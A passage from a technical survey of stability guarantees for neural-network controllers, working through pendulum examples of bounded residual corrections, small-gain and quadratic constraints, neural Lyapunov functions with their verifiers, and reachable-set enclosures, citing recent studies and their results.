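Some learned tuners change the gains much faster. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs*, Sönmez, Montecchio and colleagues (2025) let a network adjust five attitude gains during flight, each within a set percentage of its hand-tuned value. In outdoor flights, the drone's attitude errors were smaller than with the fixed gains. The percentage limits how far the gains can move but not how quickly, so even a proof that the drone is stable at every fixed setting in the range would not show that it stays stable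 while the gains change.

### A bounded correction beside a PD loop

A designer can also keep the gains fixed and add the network's output to the command, up to a limit. For the pendulum, let

u = −20x − 5x′ + r(t), with |r(t)| ≤ 1

where r is the learned correction. For small angles, the closed loop obeys

x″ + 5x′ + 10.19x = r(t)

One can treat r as a series of very short pushes. A single push of unit strength moves the rod by

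h(t) = e^(−2.5t) sin(1.985t) / 1.985

t seconds later. Once the initial motion has died out, the tilt is the sum of the responses to all past pushes:

x(t) = ∫ h(s) r(t − s) ds

with the integral running over all past times s. The correction does the most harm if it is always at its limit and its sign always matches that of h. The tilt therefore cannot exceed the integral of |h|, which is 0.102 rad, or 5.8 degrees. A constant correction of 1 already produces a lean of 1/10.19 = 0.098 rad. Reversing the correction in time with the rod's own swing adds the other 4%.

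This bound holds whatever the network computes, even if its weights are random. The total command stays below about 3.1, so a motor with a torque limit of 5 does not saturate. But the bound does not imply convergence, since the network could keep the rod rocking within those 5.8 degrees forever. It also limits the benefit, because the network can cancel the hanging weight, which pushes with a strength of 1, but not a heavier one.

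Félix-Arredondo and colleagues measured what such a correction, here from a recurrent network with eight units, adds to a well-tuned PID controller. They simulated three families of plants: a linear oscillator, an oscillator with a nonlinear spring (Duffing), and a plant whose input passes through a saturating nonlinearity (Hammerstein). For each family, a large search found one PID setting for all its plants, using at least 650 times as many simulated episodes as one training run of the network. The network's output layer started at zero, so the controller was initially identical to the tuned PID. Training then adjusted the PID settings and the network together.

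The cost was mainly the squared tracking error over 1,000 time steps. The table gives the change in cost relative to the tuned PID on plants not used in training, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Plant family | Correction, starting from the tuned PID | Correction, starting from generic gains | Tuned PID trained further, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −3.5% | −3.7% | −1.1% |
| Duffing | −3.5% | +14.0% | −0.8% |
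| Hammerstein | −1.9% | +3.0% | −1.7% |

Before testing, the researchers set a target of at least 5% improvement from a generic start, and they missed it in all three families. The improvements from the tuned start are small but statistically solid, and they persisted on plants just outside the training range. On the Hammerstein plants, further PID tuning explains most of the gain. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues added the comparison with further tuning after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. The average absolute error did not fall in any family, which suggests that the network reduced large errors but slightly increased small ones.

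The proof in this study shows that training starts exactly at the PID controller and that a small enough first step lowers the training cost, unless the gradient is zero. It does not show that the trained loop is stable, although no test run diverged. The correction was not small either. On both kinds of oscillator, the best limit on it was the actuator's full range, which lets the network override the PID controller completely. On the pendulum, the calculation above holds only for corrections of up to about 1.6, because larger ones can saturate the motor.

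The bound also requires a base loop that is known to be stable. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) adds a limited correction, learned during operation, to a frozen reinforcement-learning policy. The limit keeps the commands close to the policy's own, but if that policy's stability has been tested but not proven, nobody can calculate how far the robot might stray.

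### The small-gain condition

If the correction shrinks as the rod approaches upright, the rod can also converge. Suppose r depends on the tilt and velocity, is zero at upright, and is never larger than L times the length of the vector (x, x′). Measure each signal by the square root of its summed squares over time, as in H-infinity control. For small tilts, the PD loop turns a push into a motion (x, x′) at most g = 0.21 times as large. If w is an outside disturbance, then

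‖r‖ ≤ L g (‖r‖ + ‖w‖), and so ‖r‖ ≤ L g ‖w‖ / (1 − L g)

provided that L g is below one. A disturbance that dies out then produces a correction that dies out too, and the rod returns to upright. This is the small-gain theorem. It applies here because the PD loop makes the pendulum stable, and it allows any network with L below about 4.7.

The limit of 4.7 is close to the true limit for the most harmful corrections, since r = 5x′ would cancel all the damping. But the theorem uses only the size of the correction, so it also excludes r = −10x, which merely raises kp to 30. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that small-gain conditions are generally conservative for learned corrections and that designers usually do not enforce them.

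The same argument can show when fast gain changes are safe. Suppose kd is fixed at 5 and kp varies by up to 28 on either side of 48. With kp = 48, the loop turns a push into a tilt at most 0.0354 times as large, and 28 × 0.0354 is 0.99, which is less than 1. For small tilts, kp can therefore change between 20 and 76 at any speed without destabilising the rod. A range of 20 to 200 fails this test, which is consistent with the earlier example.

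### Quadratic constraints

A proof can accept more networks if it uses more than the size of their output. When the input of a ReLU unit changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δv between zero and Δz, so

Δv (Δz − Δv) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic constraint. A solver can combine one such constraint for each unit with the plant's equations and search for a proof that the state shrinks.

Some useful facts about the correction hold only over a whole motion, not at each moment. If the correction is a fixed function of the tilt and always pushes the rod towards upright, it acts like a spring, which can return only the energy stored in it. The integral of r x′ over time therefore never exceeds the energy stored at the start. Adding this integral quadratic constraint makes it possible to prove stability for a correction of any strength, if the motor can deliver it and there is no delay. The constraint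 correctly excludes the switching gains, because they act like a spring that stiffens while stretched and so returns more energy than the rod put in.

Training has to keep the network within such constraints. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) alternates between reinforcement learning, which improves the reward, and a projection, which moves the weights to a nearby controller with a guaranteed disk margin. The projection is slow to compute, so the algorithm skips it when a faster check succeeds. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller and its certificate together. The certificate bounds how much a disturbance can affect the closed loop, using quadratic constraints but not yet integral quadratic constraints.

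### Networks that react to prediction errors

Barbara and colleagues avoid the projection by using a structure in which ordinary training cannot destabilise the modelled loop. They start with a controller that already stabilises the plant and add an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its next measurement. The network receives only the prediction error and adds its output to the base controller's command. Control engineers call this arrangement the Youla parameterisation.

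To see why it works, consider an observer for the small-angle pendulum. It receives the same command u as the motor and corrects its estimates of angle and velocity in proportion to the prediction error e, using gains l₁ and l₂. Subtracting the observer's equations from the pendulum's gives

e″ + l₁e′ + (l₂ − 9.81)e = w

where w is the outside disturbance. The command has cancelled out, so the network cannot affect its own input. If the network is itself stable, its output dies out after the disturbance does, and the base controller brings the rod to rest. The network can therefore have a high gain without violating any small-gain limit.

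The network needs memory to make full use of this structure, and a recurrent network can be unstable by itself. Barbara and colleagues use recurrent equilibrium networks, which are contracting for every value of their trainable parameters. Contraction means that two runs with the same inputs forget their different starting states:

|q_t − p_t| ≤ β α^t |q_0 − p_0|

where q and p are the network's internal states in the two runs and α is below one. In the simplest case, a memory that keeps a fraction a of its value at every step, one can train θ and set a = tanh θ. Whatever θ becomes, a stays between −1 and 1. Recurrent equilibrium networks extend this idea to whole weight matrices, and can also impose a chosen Lipschitz bound on the network.

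For linear plants, every stabilising linear controller can in principle take this form. For nonlinear plants, contraction of the network still implies contraction of the whole loop if the sensors measure the full state. Barbara and colleagues show that contraction can fail if the sensors measure only part of the state and unknown disturbances act. They then prove a weaker property, in which the response to known inputs still contracts and the response to unknown disturbances stays bounded.

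All these results assume a stable base controller and a suitable observer, and the cancellation also assumes an accurate model. If the pendulum's motor is 20% stronger than in the observer's model, the term 0.2u appears on the right of the error equation. The network's output then affects its own input, so its gain needs a limit again. In simulations by Barbara and colleagues, their controllers learned well even with short training episodes and with rewards that did not encourage stability, conditions under which an ordinary policy can easily learn to be unstable. These simulations are evidence that the method is useful, but the stability proof does not depend on them.

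### Optimisation problems inside the policy

A policy can also compute its command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, as in the lunar lander of Vega and colleagues. Their policies solve quadratic programs, which minimise a quadratic cost subject to linear constraints, and training can adjust both the cost and the constraints. For the pendulum, the policy could minimise (u + 20x + 5x′)² subject to −5 ≤ u ≤ 5. The solution is the standard PD command, cut off at the torque limit.

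This structure guarantees that the command obeys the constraints, but not that the loop is stable. Vega and colleagues prove that a quadratic program can reproduce any ReLU network with one hidden layer. The proof uses the fact that z = max(0, a) minimises (z − a)² subject to z ≥ 0. A policy of this form can therefore have the same unsuitable gains far from its training data as an ordinary network. A designer gets a stability guarantee only by adding constraints that imply stability, as some run-time safety filters do.

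Vega and colleagues also tested the approach on a small Crazyflie drone in a 5 m/s crosswind. The policy solved a quadratic program 45 times a second to plan a short motion, and a faster onboard controller followed each plan. Over five flights, the policy reached its target position much faster than two hand-tuned MPC controllers and, unlike them, removed the steady-state error. Training had also tuned the policy's wind estimator, while the hand-tuned controllers used a fixed setting for wind estimation, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the planner.

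### Disturbance observers

The component that estimated the wind is a disturbance observer. It compares the measured motion with the motion that a model predicts and attributes the difference to an unknown force, which the controller can then cancel. On the pendulum, an observer with gain L updates its estimate ŵ of a push w according to

ŵ′ = L(w − ŵ)

It does not need to measure w, because the model gives it as x″ − 9.81 sin x − u. If the command becomes u = −20x − 5x′ − ŵ and L is 1, substituting and integrating gives, for small tilts,

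u = −25x − 6x′ − 10.19 ∫ x dt

apart from a constant set by the starting conditions. A PD loop with this observer is therefore a PID controller, and its gains lie well inside the exact stable region. It removes the lean caused by the hanging weight, as an integral term should.

*PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such an observer to a learned policy for a four-legged robot. The policy sends joint targets to PD loops, the observer estimates a disturbance torque at each joint, and the controller subtracts the estimate from the motor command. The policy also receives the estimate as an input. The observer runs throughout training, so the policy learns on a robot whose disturbances are already partly cancelled. If the disturbance never changes faster than d, the estimation error eventually stays within d/L.

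Han and colleagues set L to 1, which makes the observer slow. A tenth of a second after a sudden push, the estimate includes only about 10% of the push. The disturbance d also includes errors in the model, which depend on how the robot moves, so assuming a limit on d partly assumes that the robot is already moving in an orderly way. The proof covers the estimate, not whether the robot stays upright.

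The evidence for the whole system comes from experiments. In simulations with eleven changes to the robot's load, motors and surroundings, the system's error in following velocity commands was on average 57.0% lower than that of a baseline policy and 18.1% lower than that of HIMLoco, a stronger learned method. The real robot carried 11.5 kg, nearly its own mass, although training had included at most 3 kg of added mass.

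*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) combines an observer with a bounded correction on a six-joint arm. Nonlinear MPC moves the arm, and the observer cancels disturbances slower than about 1.8 Hz. A network adds a correction for what remains, such as friction and faster vibration. The limit on this correction varies with the arm's state and is derived from input-to-state stability, the property that the error eventually stays within a bound set by the size of the disturbance, like the pendulum's 5.8-degree bound.

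A proof shows that the tracking error stays within a calculated envelope whatever the network outputs. On the real arm, the network's correction reduced the error by 27.8%, and by 38.0% when the arm's base vibrated in a way not included in training. Neither improvement follows from the proof, which would apply equally to an untrained network. The proof also holds on the real arm only to the extent that the base controller's stability analysis does.

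## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions

A stability analysis of this kind usually uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that decreases along every motion. An engineer can look for such a function for any controller, including a neural network that commands the motor directly. It is hard to find one and to prove that it decreases in every state of a region, not only in the states someone has checked.

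### The conditions

Let s be the state, with the target at s = 0, and let s′ = f(s) describe the closed loop, controller included. In continuous time, a function V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the target if

V(0) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other s in the region

V̇(s) = ∇V(s) · f(s) < 0 for every other s in the region

Here ∇V is the slope of V in each direction, so V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the plant moves. An engineer can calculate V̇ at any state without solving the equations of motion. In discrete time, where f(s) is the state one step later, the last condition becomes V(f(s)) − V(s) < 0.

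Near upright, the pendulum with the standard PD gains obeys x″ = −10.19x − 5x′. Its energy, x′²/2 + 5.095x², changes at the rate −5x′². This is not quite enough, because the rate is zero whenever the rod is momentarily at rest, even at a tilt. A cross term solves the problem:

V = 15.19x² + 2xx′ + x′²

This equals 14.19x² + (x + x′)², so it is positive everywhere except at the target. Its rate of change is

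V̇ = 30.38xx′ + 2x′² + 2(x + x′)x″ = −20.38x² − 8x′²

which is negative everywhere except at the target. The same V also decreases in every state of the full pendulum, with 9.81 sin x in place of 9.81x, provided that the motor can deliver any torque.

If the torque limit is 5, V no longer decreases everywhere, and the proof covers only a level set, the set of all states with V ≤ c. Suppose the level set is bounded and V decreases at every point of it except the target. A motion that starts inside can't leave, because V would have to rise above c. V also can't level off at a positive value, because the motion would then stay where V falls at no less than some fixed rate, and V would eventually become negative, which is impossible. V therefore goes to zero and the state goes to the target, so the whole level set lies inside the region of attraction.

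For the pendulum with the torque limit, this works for c = 1.25. The set includes a rod at rest at 0.28 rad (16 degrees), but the loop actually recovers from about 30 degrees. The shape of V causes this gap. At a tilt of 0.24 rad and an outward velocity of 0.46 rad/s, V is rising, yet the rod turns round at about 0.28 rad and comes back. That state is a counterexample only to this choice of V, and a better-shaped function would cover it.

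A decreasing V at one state does not prove that the rod will return to upright from there. At 0.6 rad, with the rod moving back towards upright at 0.05 rad/s, V is decreasing, but the motor is too weak to get it upright and the rod falls.

In discrete time the state can also jump over the edge of the checked region in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore calculate a larger region that contains every possible next state, and choose c below the smallest value of V in the ring between the two regions. A motion that starts where V is below c can't land in the ring, because V would have to increase.

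The choice between the two versions affects what the proof covers. With ten times the standard gains, the pendulum's continuous loop is stable and has a Lyapunov function. But if a computer runs the same control law and holds each command for 50 milliseconds, the tilt changes sign and grows by about half at every step.

### The learner-verifier loop

For a linear loop, an engineer finds V by solving a matrix equation. Polynomial systems have a method too, based on writing functions as sums of squares, but it becomes expensive as the number of state variables grows. For a loop that contains a neural network, most researchers now make V a second network and train it. The procedure of Ledesma Martin and Pauli is typical:

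1. Train the controller network to imitate a linear controller, since training from random weights often fails.
2. Train V for this controller on sampled states, penalising any state in which V fails to decrease.
3. Train both networks together. Every few rounds, start from random states, follow the gradient towards larger violations, and add the violating states to the data.
4. Give both networks to a verifier. If it finds a violating state, add that state to the data and return to step 3. If it proves that none exists, stop.

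The penalty in steps 2 and 3 is max(0, V(f(s)) − V(s) + δ), where δ is a small safety margin. The gradient search is fast but can miss violations, which the slower verifier can rule out. The loop is not guaranteed to end.

Designers can make verification easier by building some of the conditions into the networks. Subtracting the controller's output at the target from its output at every state guarantees the right command at the target. Without this step, the target might not be a resting point. For example, the pendulum policy that outputs 0.2 at upright makes the pendulum lean. V can also be built to be positive everywhere except at the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use V = ½‖G(s) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between μ²/2 and ν²/2 times the squared distance from the target, so the verifier only has to check that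 V decreases.

On a simulated pendulum, this structure passed the verifier on the first attempt in all five training runs, while an ordinary network needed about five attempts on average. Its final region also had an average area 2.5 times that of a simple quadratic V. On a path-following vehicle, however, the quadratic V gave a region 2.3 times as large as the structured network's. The pendulum was also easy to control, because its motor can deliver eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

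The choice of training states matters as much as the choice of network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, point out that their final region for a cart-pole fills less than 1% of the box they trained in. Random samples would almost all fall outside it. Their first stage relies on a theorem by Zubov, which describes the region of attraction exactly. One function that satisfies the theorem is

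W(s) = tanh( a ∫ ‖s(t)‖^p dt )

where s(t) is the motion that starts from s, the integral runs over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. If the motion converges quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below one. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and W is one. Training a network to approximate W gives a running estimate of the region's edge, and the algorithm draws half of its samples from inside the edge and half from beyond it. It also enlarges the training box whenever simulated motions leave the box and still converge. The second stage is the usual search for counterexamples.

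On the cart-pole, controllers trained with only the first stage passed every test with simulated motions but none of the formal proofs, and those trained with only the second stage failed both. Controllers trained with the complete procedure passed both in all five training runs.

### Three kinds of verifier

**SMT solvers.** An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. An engineer gives it the formula "this state violates a Lyapunov condition", and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that no such state exists. dReal, the most common solver in this field, handles functions such as sine and tanh. It divides the region into boxes, calculates an interval that contains every value of V̇ on each box, and splits any box whose interval includes nonnegative values (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026, *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*).

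These intervals can be very loose. For example, the formula for the pendulum's V̇ contains 30.38xx′ and −30.38xx′, which cancel. If the solver bounds the two terms separately on the box where x and x′ both lie between 0.1 and 0.2, it can only place their sum between −0.91 and 0.91. The upper bound on V̇ is then +0.63, although the true value never exceeds −0.28. Splitting each side of the box into four is enough to prove that V̇ is negative, because the upper bound is negative on all sixteen smaller boxes. But the same split produces 4,096 boxes with six state variables and about 17 million with twelve.

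If a box is still undecided when it shrinks below the solver's precision, dReal reports it as a possible violation. The reported violation may therefore be a false alarm, but if dReal returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists.

**Mixed-integer programming.** This method represents each ReLU unit exactly. If a unit's weighted sum ẑ can lie anywhere between l < 0 and h > 0 in a given cell of the state space, the program introduces a variable a that is either 0 or 1 and requires

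z − r = ẑ, 0 ≤ z ≤ h a, 0 ≤ r ≤ −l(1 − a)

When a = 1, r must be zero and the output z equals ẑ, and when a = 0, z is zero. An optimiser then finds the maximum of V(f(s)) − V(s) in the cell. If this is negative, V decreases at every step from that cell. The plant's nonlinear functions, such as the sine in the pendulum, do not fit this form, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli replace them with straight-line upper and lower bounds.

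In the worst case, the optimiser has to consider every combination of zeros and ones, and their number doubles with each undecided unit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a mixed-integer method from 2021 in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*. Its successful runs took an hour and a half on average to find and verify a controller for a pendulum. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a tool that certifies deep ReLU networks, aims to reduce the computing time by running an exact enumeration in parallel.

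**Bound propagation.** The tool alpha-beta-CROWN treats the Lyapunov condition, including the plant, the controller and V, as one chain of simple operations. It bounds each operation above and below with linear functions and carries these bounds through the chain. Because the bounds are functions of the inputs rather than numbers, terms that depend on the same input can partly cancel. If the bounds are too loose to prove the condition, the tool splits the region and bounds each part again, dropping parts once it has proved the condition there. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that many control problems reduce to inequalities of this kind.

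In continuous time, the tool must also bound ∇V, and then the product of ∇V and f. Li and colleagues added tighter bounds for the slopes of tanh and sigmoid units. Earlier methods ran the verifier repeatedly to find the largest level c that passes, which took a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' method instead lowers c whenever it finds a violation near the edge and keeps what it has already proved.

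On six problems with two state variables, dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours per problem, while alpha-beta-CROWN took less than four seconds. The reported speed-up of 40 to 10,000 times comes from these problems. On the cart-pole, which has four state variables, dReal returned no answer and alpha-beta-CROWN took 21 hours, about 20,000 times longer than on the two-variable problems.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks whose curvature has a known bound, which gives tighter estimates on each box than straight lines do. Each box takes a little longer to check, but the verifier needs far fewer of them.

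### Trouble near the target

Every verifier has difficulty close to the target, where V and V̇ both go to zero. Any box that contains the target contains a point where V̇ is exactly zero, so no bound can show that V̇ is negative on the whole box. Rounding also makes it hard to check the sign of V̇ when its value is very small. For the pendulum at rest at 0.001 rad, V̇ is about −0.00002, which is smaller in magnitude than the precision of 0.0001 that Hu and colleagues set in dReal.

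The simplest answer is to leave a small ball around the target out of the proof. The proof then shows at best that the state gets close to the target, which may be enough for a robot. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this and state that their proof does not establish asymptotic stability.

Lu and colleagues show that the gap can also allow invalid functions to pass. They ran two earlier methods on many versions of a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, leaving out a radius of 0.2 around the target for the pendulum and 0.1 for the vehicle. Some of the functions that passed violated the conditions all around the target, in an area just small enough to fit in the gap. Another passed even though it was not a Lyapunov function at all, because training had produced a function that exploited the gap. Their own method has no gap, but it checks the conditions only on a dense grid of points, so it does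 not prove that they hold everywhere.

Li and colleagues leave a small level set, V ≤ c₁, out of the check instead of a ball. If V decreases everywhere between c₁ and a larger level c₂, and no trajectory can escape through the side of the checked region, then every trajectory that starts with V below c₂ enters the small set in finite time and stays there. It may still keep moving within that set.

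A hand-derived proof can also close the gap. Close to the target, any smooth closed loop behaves almost like its linear approximation, for which a quadratic Lyapunov function is easy to find. The remaining work is to bound the curvature that the approximation ignores and calculate how far from the target the quadratic function still decreases. If this distance exceeds the radius of the ball by enough, the two proofs leave no gap between them. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, derive such a distance from the size of the network's weights and use dReal outside it.

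Hu and colleagues use the same idea for networks that also control the plant. For a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, they left out a region of radius 0.04 in scaled units, and their local analysis allowed a radius of up to 0.062. However, they estimated the curvature as the largest value among many sampled points, so this part of the argument isn't strictly a proof. An interval calculation over the same region could fix this.

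### How large a system can be certified?

Researchers have represented Lyapunov functions with small neural networks since at least 1993. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues used Lyapunov functions to give stability guarantees for reinforcement learning with a model of the plant. In 2019, "Neural Lyapunov Control" by Chang, Roohi and Gao used the learner-verifier loop to find a neural V and a controller, with dReal as the verifier. The controller was linear, so the neural network served mainly to prove stability. According to Li and colleagues, the convergence guarantees of this method and a later one are unsound because neither method ensured that the controller gave the right command at the target.

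According to Ledesma Martin and Pauli, Dai and colleagues trained neural controllers with mixed-integer verification in 2021, for plants also represented by neural networks. Wu and colleagues extended this to more general plants in 2023, and from 2024 others used bound propagation. The table lists some recent results. Its volumes are in the units of each system's state, so they can't be compared between systems.

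| System | State variables | Region | Verification time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | Volume 2,947 | 3.6 s | Proof of convergence to a small set | Li and colleagues |
| Pendulum, discrete time | 2 | Volume 821 | 4.3 min, with training | Proof of decrease outside a small gap | Ledesma Martin and Pauli |
| Magnetic levitation | 3 | Level set within 1.5 mm of the target gap | Not reported | Proof of convergence, apart from the sampled curvature | Hu and colleagues |
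| Cart-pole | 4 | Volume 306 | 21 hours | Proof of convergence to a small set | Li and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Level set V ≤ 0.2 | 58 hours | Proof that motions never leave | Li and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Volume 6.6 million | None | Search found no violation | Li and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Volume 1.2 billion | None | Over a million simulated motions converged | Li and colleagues |

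Li and colleagues report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The largest figure is for the planar quadrotor, where they searched hard for violations but did not prove that none exist. The largest gain with a complete proof is about 330 times, for the cart-pole. The lower figure is also too high, since their region for the double integrator (a mass that a motor pushes along a line) is only 2.3 times as large as the best earlier one. These ratios compare volumes, so gains look bigger in higher dimensions. A factor of 330 over the cart-pole's four state variables is an average of 4.3 in each direction.

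For the planar quadrotor, they could prove only bounded behaviour. They showed that V decreases throughout a very thin shell around the level set V ≤ 0.2, so no motion can cross the shell outwards. The proof does not cover behaviour in the region the shell encloses. On the twelve-variable quadrotor, longer searches often found violations even after extended training.

The largest system in the table with a proof of convergence therefore has four state variables. Discrete-time proofs may work for systems with six, because they compare two values of V and avoid the product of ∇V and f. The 2026 edition of an annual contest for verification tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), includes a Lyapunov problem for the planar quadrotor. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, and each task covers one randomly chosen ring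 of states between two levels of V.

A humanoid with 29 joints has about 70 state variables, including the position and motion of its trunk. An ordinary walking policy also has about 190,000 weights, compared with 177 parameters in the controller that Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified. No verifier discussed here is close to handling a complete walking robot, though verifying a single joint or a simplified model of balance is feasible.

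### Training with a Lyapunov-style loss

Several reinforcement-learning methods borrow the conditions without the verifier. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network L alongside the policy. For each recorded step, its loss includes

max(0, −L) + max(0, ΔL/Δt + μ)

where ΔL/Δt is the change in L per unit of time and μ is the slowest decrease they want. A further term pushes L to zero at the goal. The policy then pays a penalty for every step on which L fails to decrease fast enough. Training needs no equations for the plant, so the method also works on systems far too large for a verifier.

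Training this way seems to help. On a standard simulated pendulum, the policy trained with SAC settled closer to upright than policies from four other methods, and it learned from fewer steps. On a simulated quadrotor, a PPO version of the method followed a path more accurately than ordinary PPO.

The conditions still failed in some states of the pendulum, though less often than with two earlier methods of the same kind. Gill and Constantiescu suggest that a loss of zero would certify stability, but it would cover only the recorded steps, and they leave stability guarantees to future work. The cart-pole controllers show that a controller can pass every simulation without passing any stability proof.

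Such a loss is mainly useful for guiding training. It may produce a better starting controller for a verifier, and it may be the only practical way to use Lyapunov's conditions on large robots, but it does not give engineers a region of attraction they can rely on.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply only to the equations used to model the robot. If the real motor is weaker than the modeled one or the sensor readings arrive late, the theorem is still true but doesn't guarantee that the robot is stable. The same objection applies to PID theory, but the exact gain region covers every plant within three bounds, whereas most neural certificates cover a single model.

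A Lyapunov function can cover more than one model. Suppose the pendulum's motor has k times its assumed strength. For small tilts,

V̇ = (19.62 − 40k)x² + 50(1 − k)xx′ + (2 − 10k)x′²

This is negative in every state except the target for any k between 0.73 and 3.6. The V found for k = 1 therefore proves stability across that range, even if k changes from moment to moment, because V keeps falling at every value in it. The loop is stable for every constant k above 0.49, so the proof does not cover the stable values between 0.49 and 0.73 or those above 3.6.

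Hu and colleagues build this kind of margin into training. They assume that the plant's equations are a weighted sum of known terms, such as sin x and u, with unknown weights, and estimate the weights from recorded motion. If the recordings contain noise of limited size, many sets of weights fit them. The controller must then satisfy

2V̇ + α‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + ‖q‖²/α < 0

where V̇ uses the estimated weights, Δ describes the largest possible noise, and q is small where the recordings determine the plant well. Training chooses the positive number α along with the networks. The two added terms cover the worst error that the noise could have caused, so one proof holds for every plant that fits the data.

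This answers the objection for errors in the weights, but not for terms missing from the list. Most lists would leave out delays, play in the gears and slipping feet. The noise affects only the recordings, and the proof also assumes that no disturbance acts once the controller is running.

Random disturbances during operation need a different theorem. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, replace V̇ with the expected rate of change of V, which includes an extra term for the noise. If this rate is negative throughout the level set V ≤ c, except at the target, a motion that starts at s converges without ever leaving the set with probability at least

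1 − V(s)/c

Because V falls on average, its chance of reaching the level c is at most V(s)/c. If the chance were greater, the average of V would have to exceed its starting value, V(s).

Suppose random gusts push the pendulum's rod with a strength proportional to its tilt. With the torque limit of 5, the motor does not saturate while V is below 0.61. From rest at 0.1 rad, V is 0.15, so the rod returns with a probability of at least 75%. From rest at 0.05 rad, the probability is at least 94%. This bound is the same for faint and strong gusts, as long as the expected rate of change of V stays negative, so it can be very pessimistic.

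The theorem also requires the noise to vanish at the target. This excludes sensor noise and steady vibration, which keep a real robot constantly moving slightly. Su and colleagues verified one example, an oscillator with two state variables. If disturbances persist, an engineer can prove at most that behaviour stays bounded, either for all time or, by computing reachable sets, for a limited period.

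## Computing every state the robot can reach

An engineer can prove that a robot's behaviour stays bounded for a limited period by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states during that period. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, none of those starting states leads to a failure in that time. The calculation doesn't require a Lyapunov function, and it can account for disturbances that never stop.

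For most nonlinear plants with a neural network in the loop, the exact reachable set is too hard to compute. Software instead computes an enclosure, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one.

### One control step

The simplest method repeats four steps:

1. Start with a box of states, which is a range for each state variable.
2. Calculate a range that contains every command the network could output for a state in the box.
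3. Calculate a new box that contains every state the plant could reach during one control step, under any of those commands and any allowed disturbance.
4. Check that the new box does not touch the unsafe set, then start again from it.

If no box touches the unsafe set, the calculation proves bounded behaviour for the whole period. If one does, the result is "unknown". Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this result is uninformative, because the robot may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too large.

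Suppose the pendulum has the standard PD gains and starts with a tilt between 0.1 and 0.2 rad and a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 rad/s. Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate the motion, gives the state 0.05 seconds later as

x_next = x + 0.05x′

x′_next = x′ + 0.05(9.81 sin x + u)

The command u lies between −4.5 and −1.5, and the pull of gravity between 0.98 and 1.95. Treating these ranges as independent gives a next velocity between −0.276 and 0.122. The upper limit cannot be reached, because it combines a command of −1.5, which occurs only at a tilt of 0.1 rad and a velocity of −0.1, with the pull of gravity at 0.2 rad and a velocity of +0.1.

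Substituting the control law before calculating any ranges avoids this:

x′_next = 0.75x′ + 0.05(9.81 sin x − 20x)

The velocity now lies between −0.178 and 0.024, a range half as wide. The extra width in the earlier answer is called dependency error.

Bound propagation can supply linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output, which are needed because a network has no short formula to substitute. If these bounds prove that a policy's command stays within 0.1 of the PD command throughout the box, the velocity lies between −0.183 and 0.029. A disturbance is just as easy to include. A push of up to 0.5 in either direction, changing at every step, would widen this range by 0.025 at each end.

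Euler's method also introduces an error. If the rod starts at rest at 0.2 rad, the method's first step leaves it there, whereas the real rod would move back by about 0.0026 rad in that time. A proof about the real motion must add a bound on this error and also cover the states between control steps.

### How looseness accumulates

Each box is the starting point for the next, so any excess width grows along with the rest. The pendulum's tilt range is 0.1 rad wide at the start. After ten steps, or half a second, its width depends heavily on the method:

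| Method | Width of the tilt range after 0.5 s |
|---|---|
| Command and state treated as independent | 1.6 rad |
| Dependence kept within each step | 0.22 rad |
| Dependence kept across all steps | 0.07 rad |

With independent ranges, the boxes soon grow by about 42% per step. By the ninth step they include tilts beyond 0.5 rad, so the method cannot prove that the pendulum stays within that limit, even though it never tilts more than 0.21 rad from these starting states.

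The analysis still overestimates the reachable states if it keeps the dependence only within each step. After one step, states with larger tilts tend to have lower velocities, so the true set is a slanted parallelogram. An upright box around it has extra corners that the pendulum cannot reach, such as a state with both the largest tilt and the largest velocity. The next step starts from the whole box, including these corners. This wrapping error makes the boxes grow by about 8% per step, while the true set shrinks by about 12% per step on average.

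### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

A zonotope is a set that can slant. It consists of all the points

s = c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …

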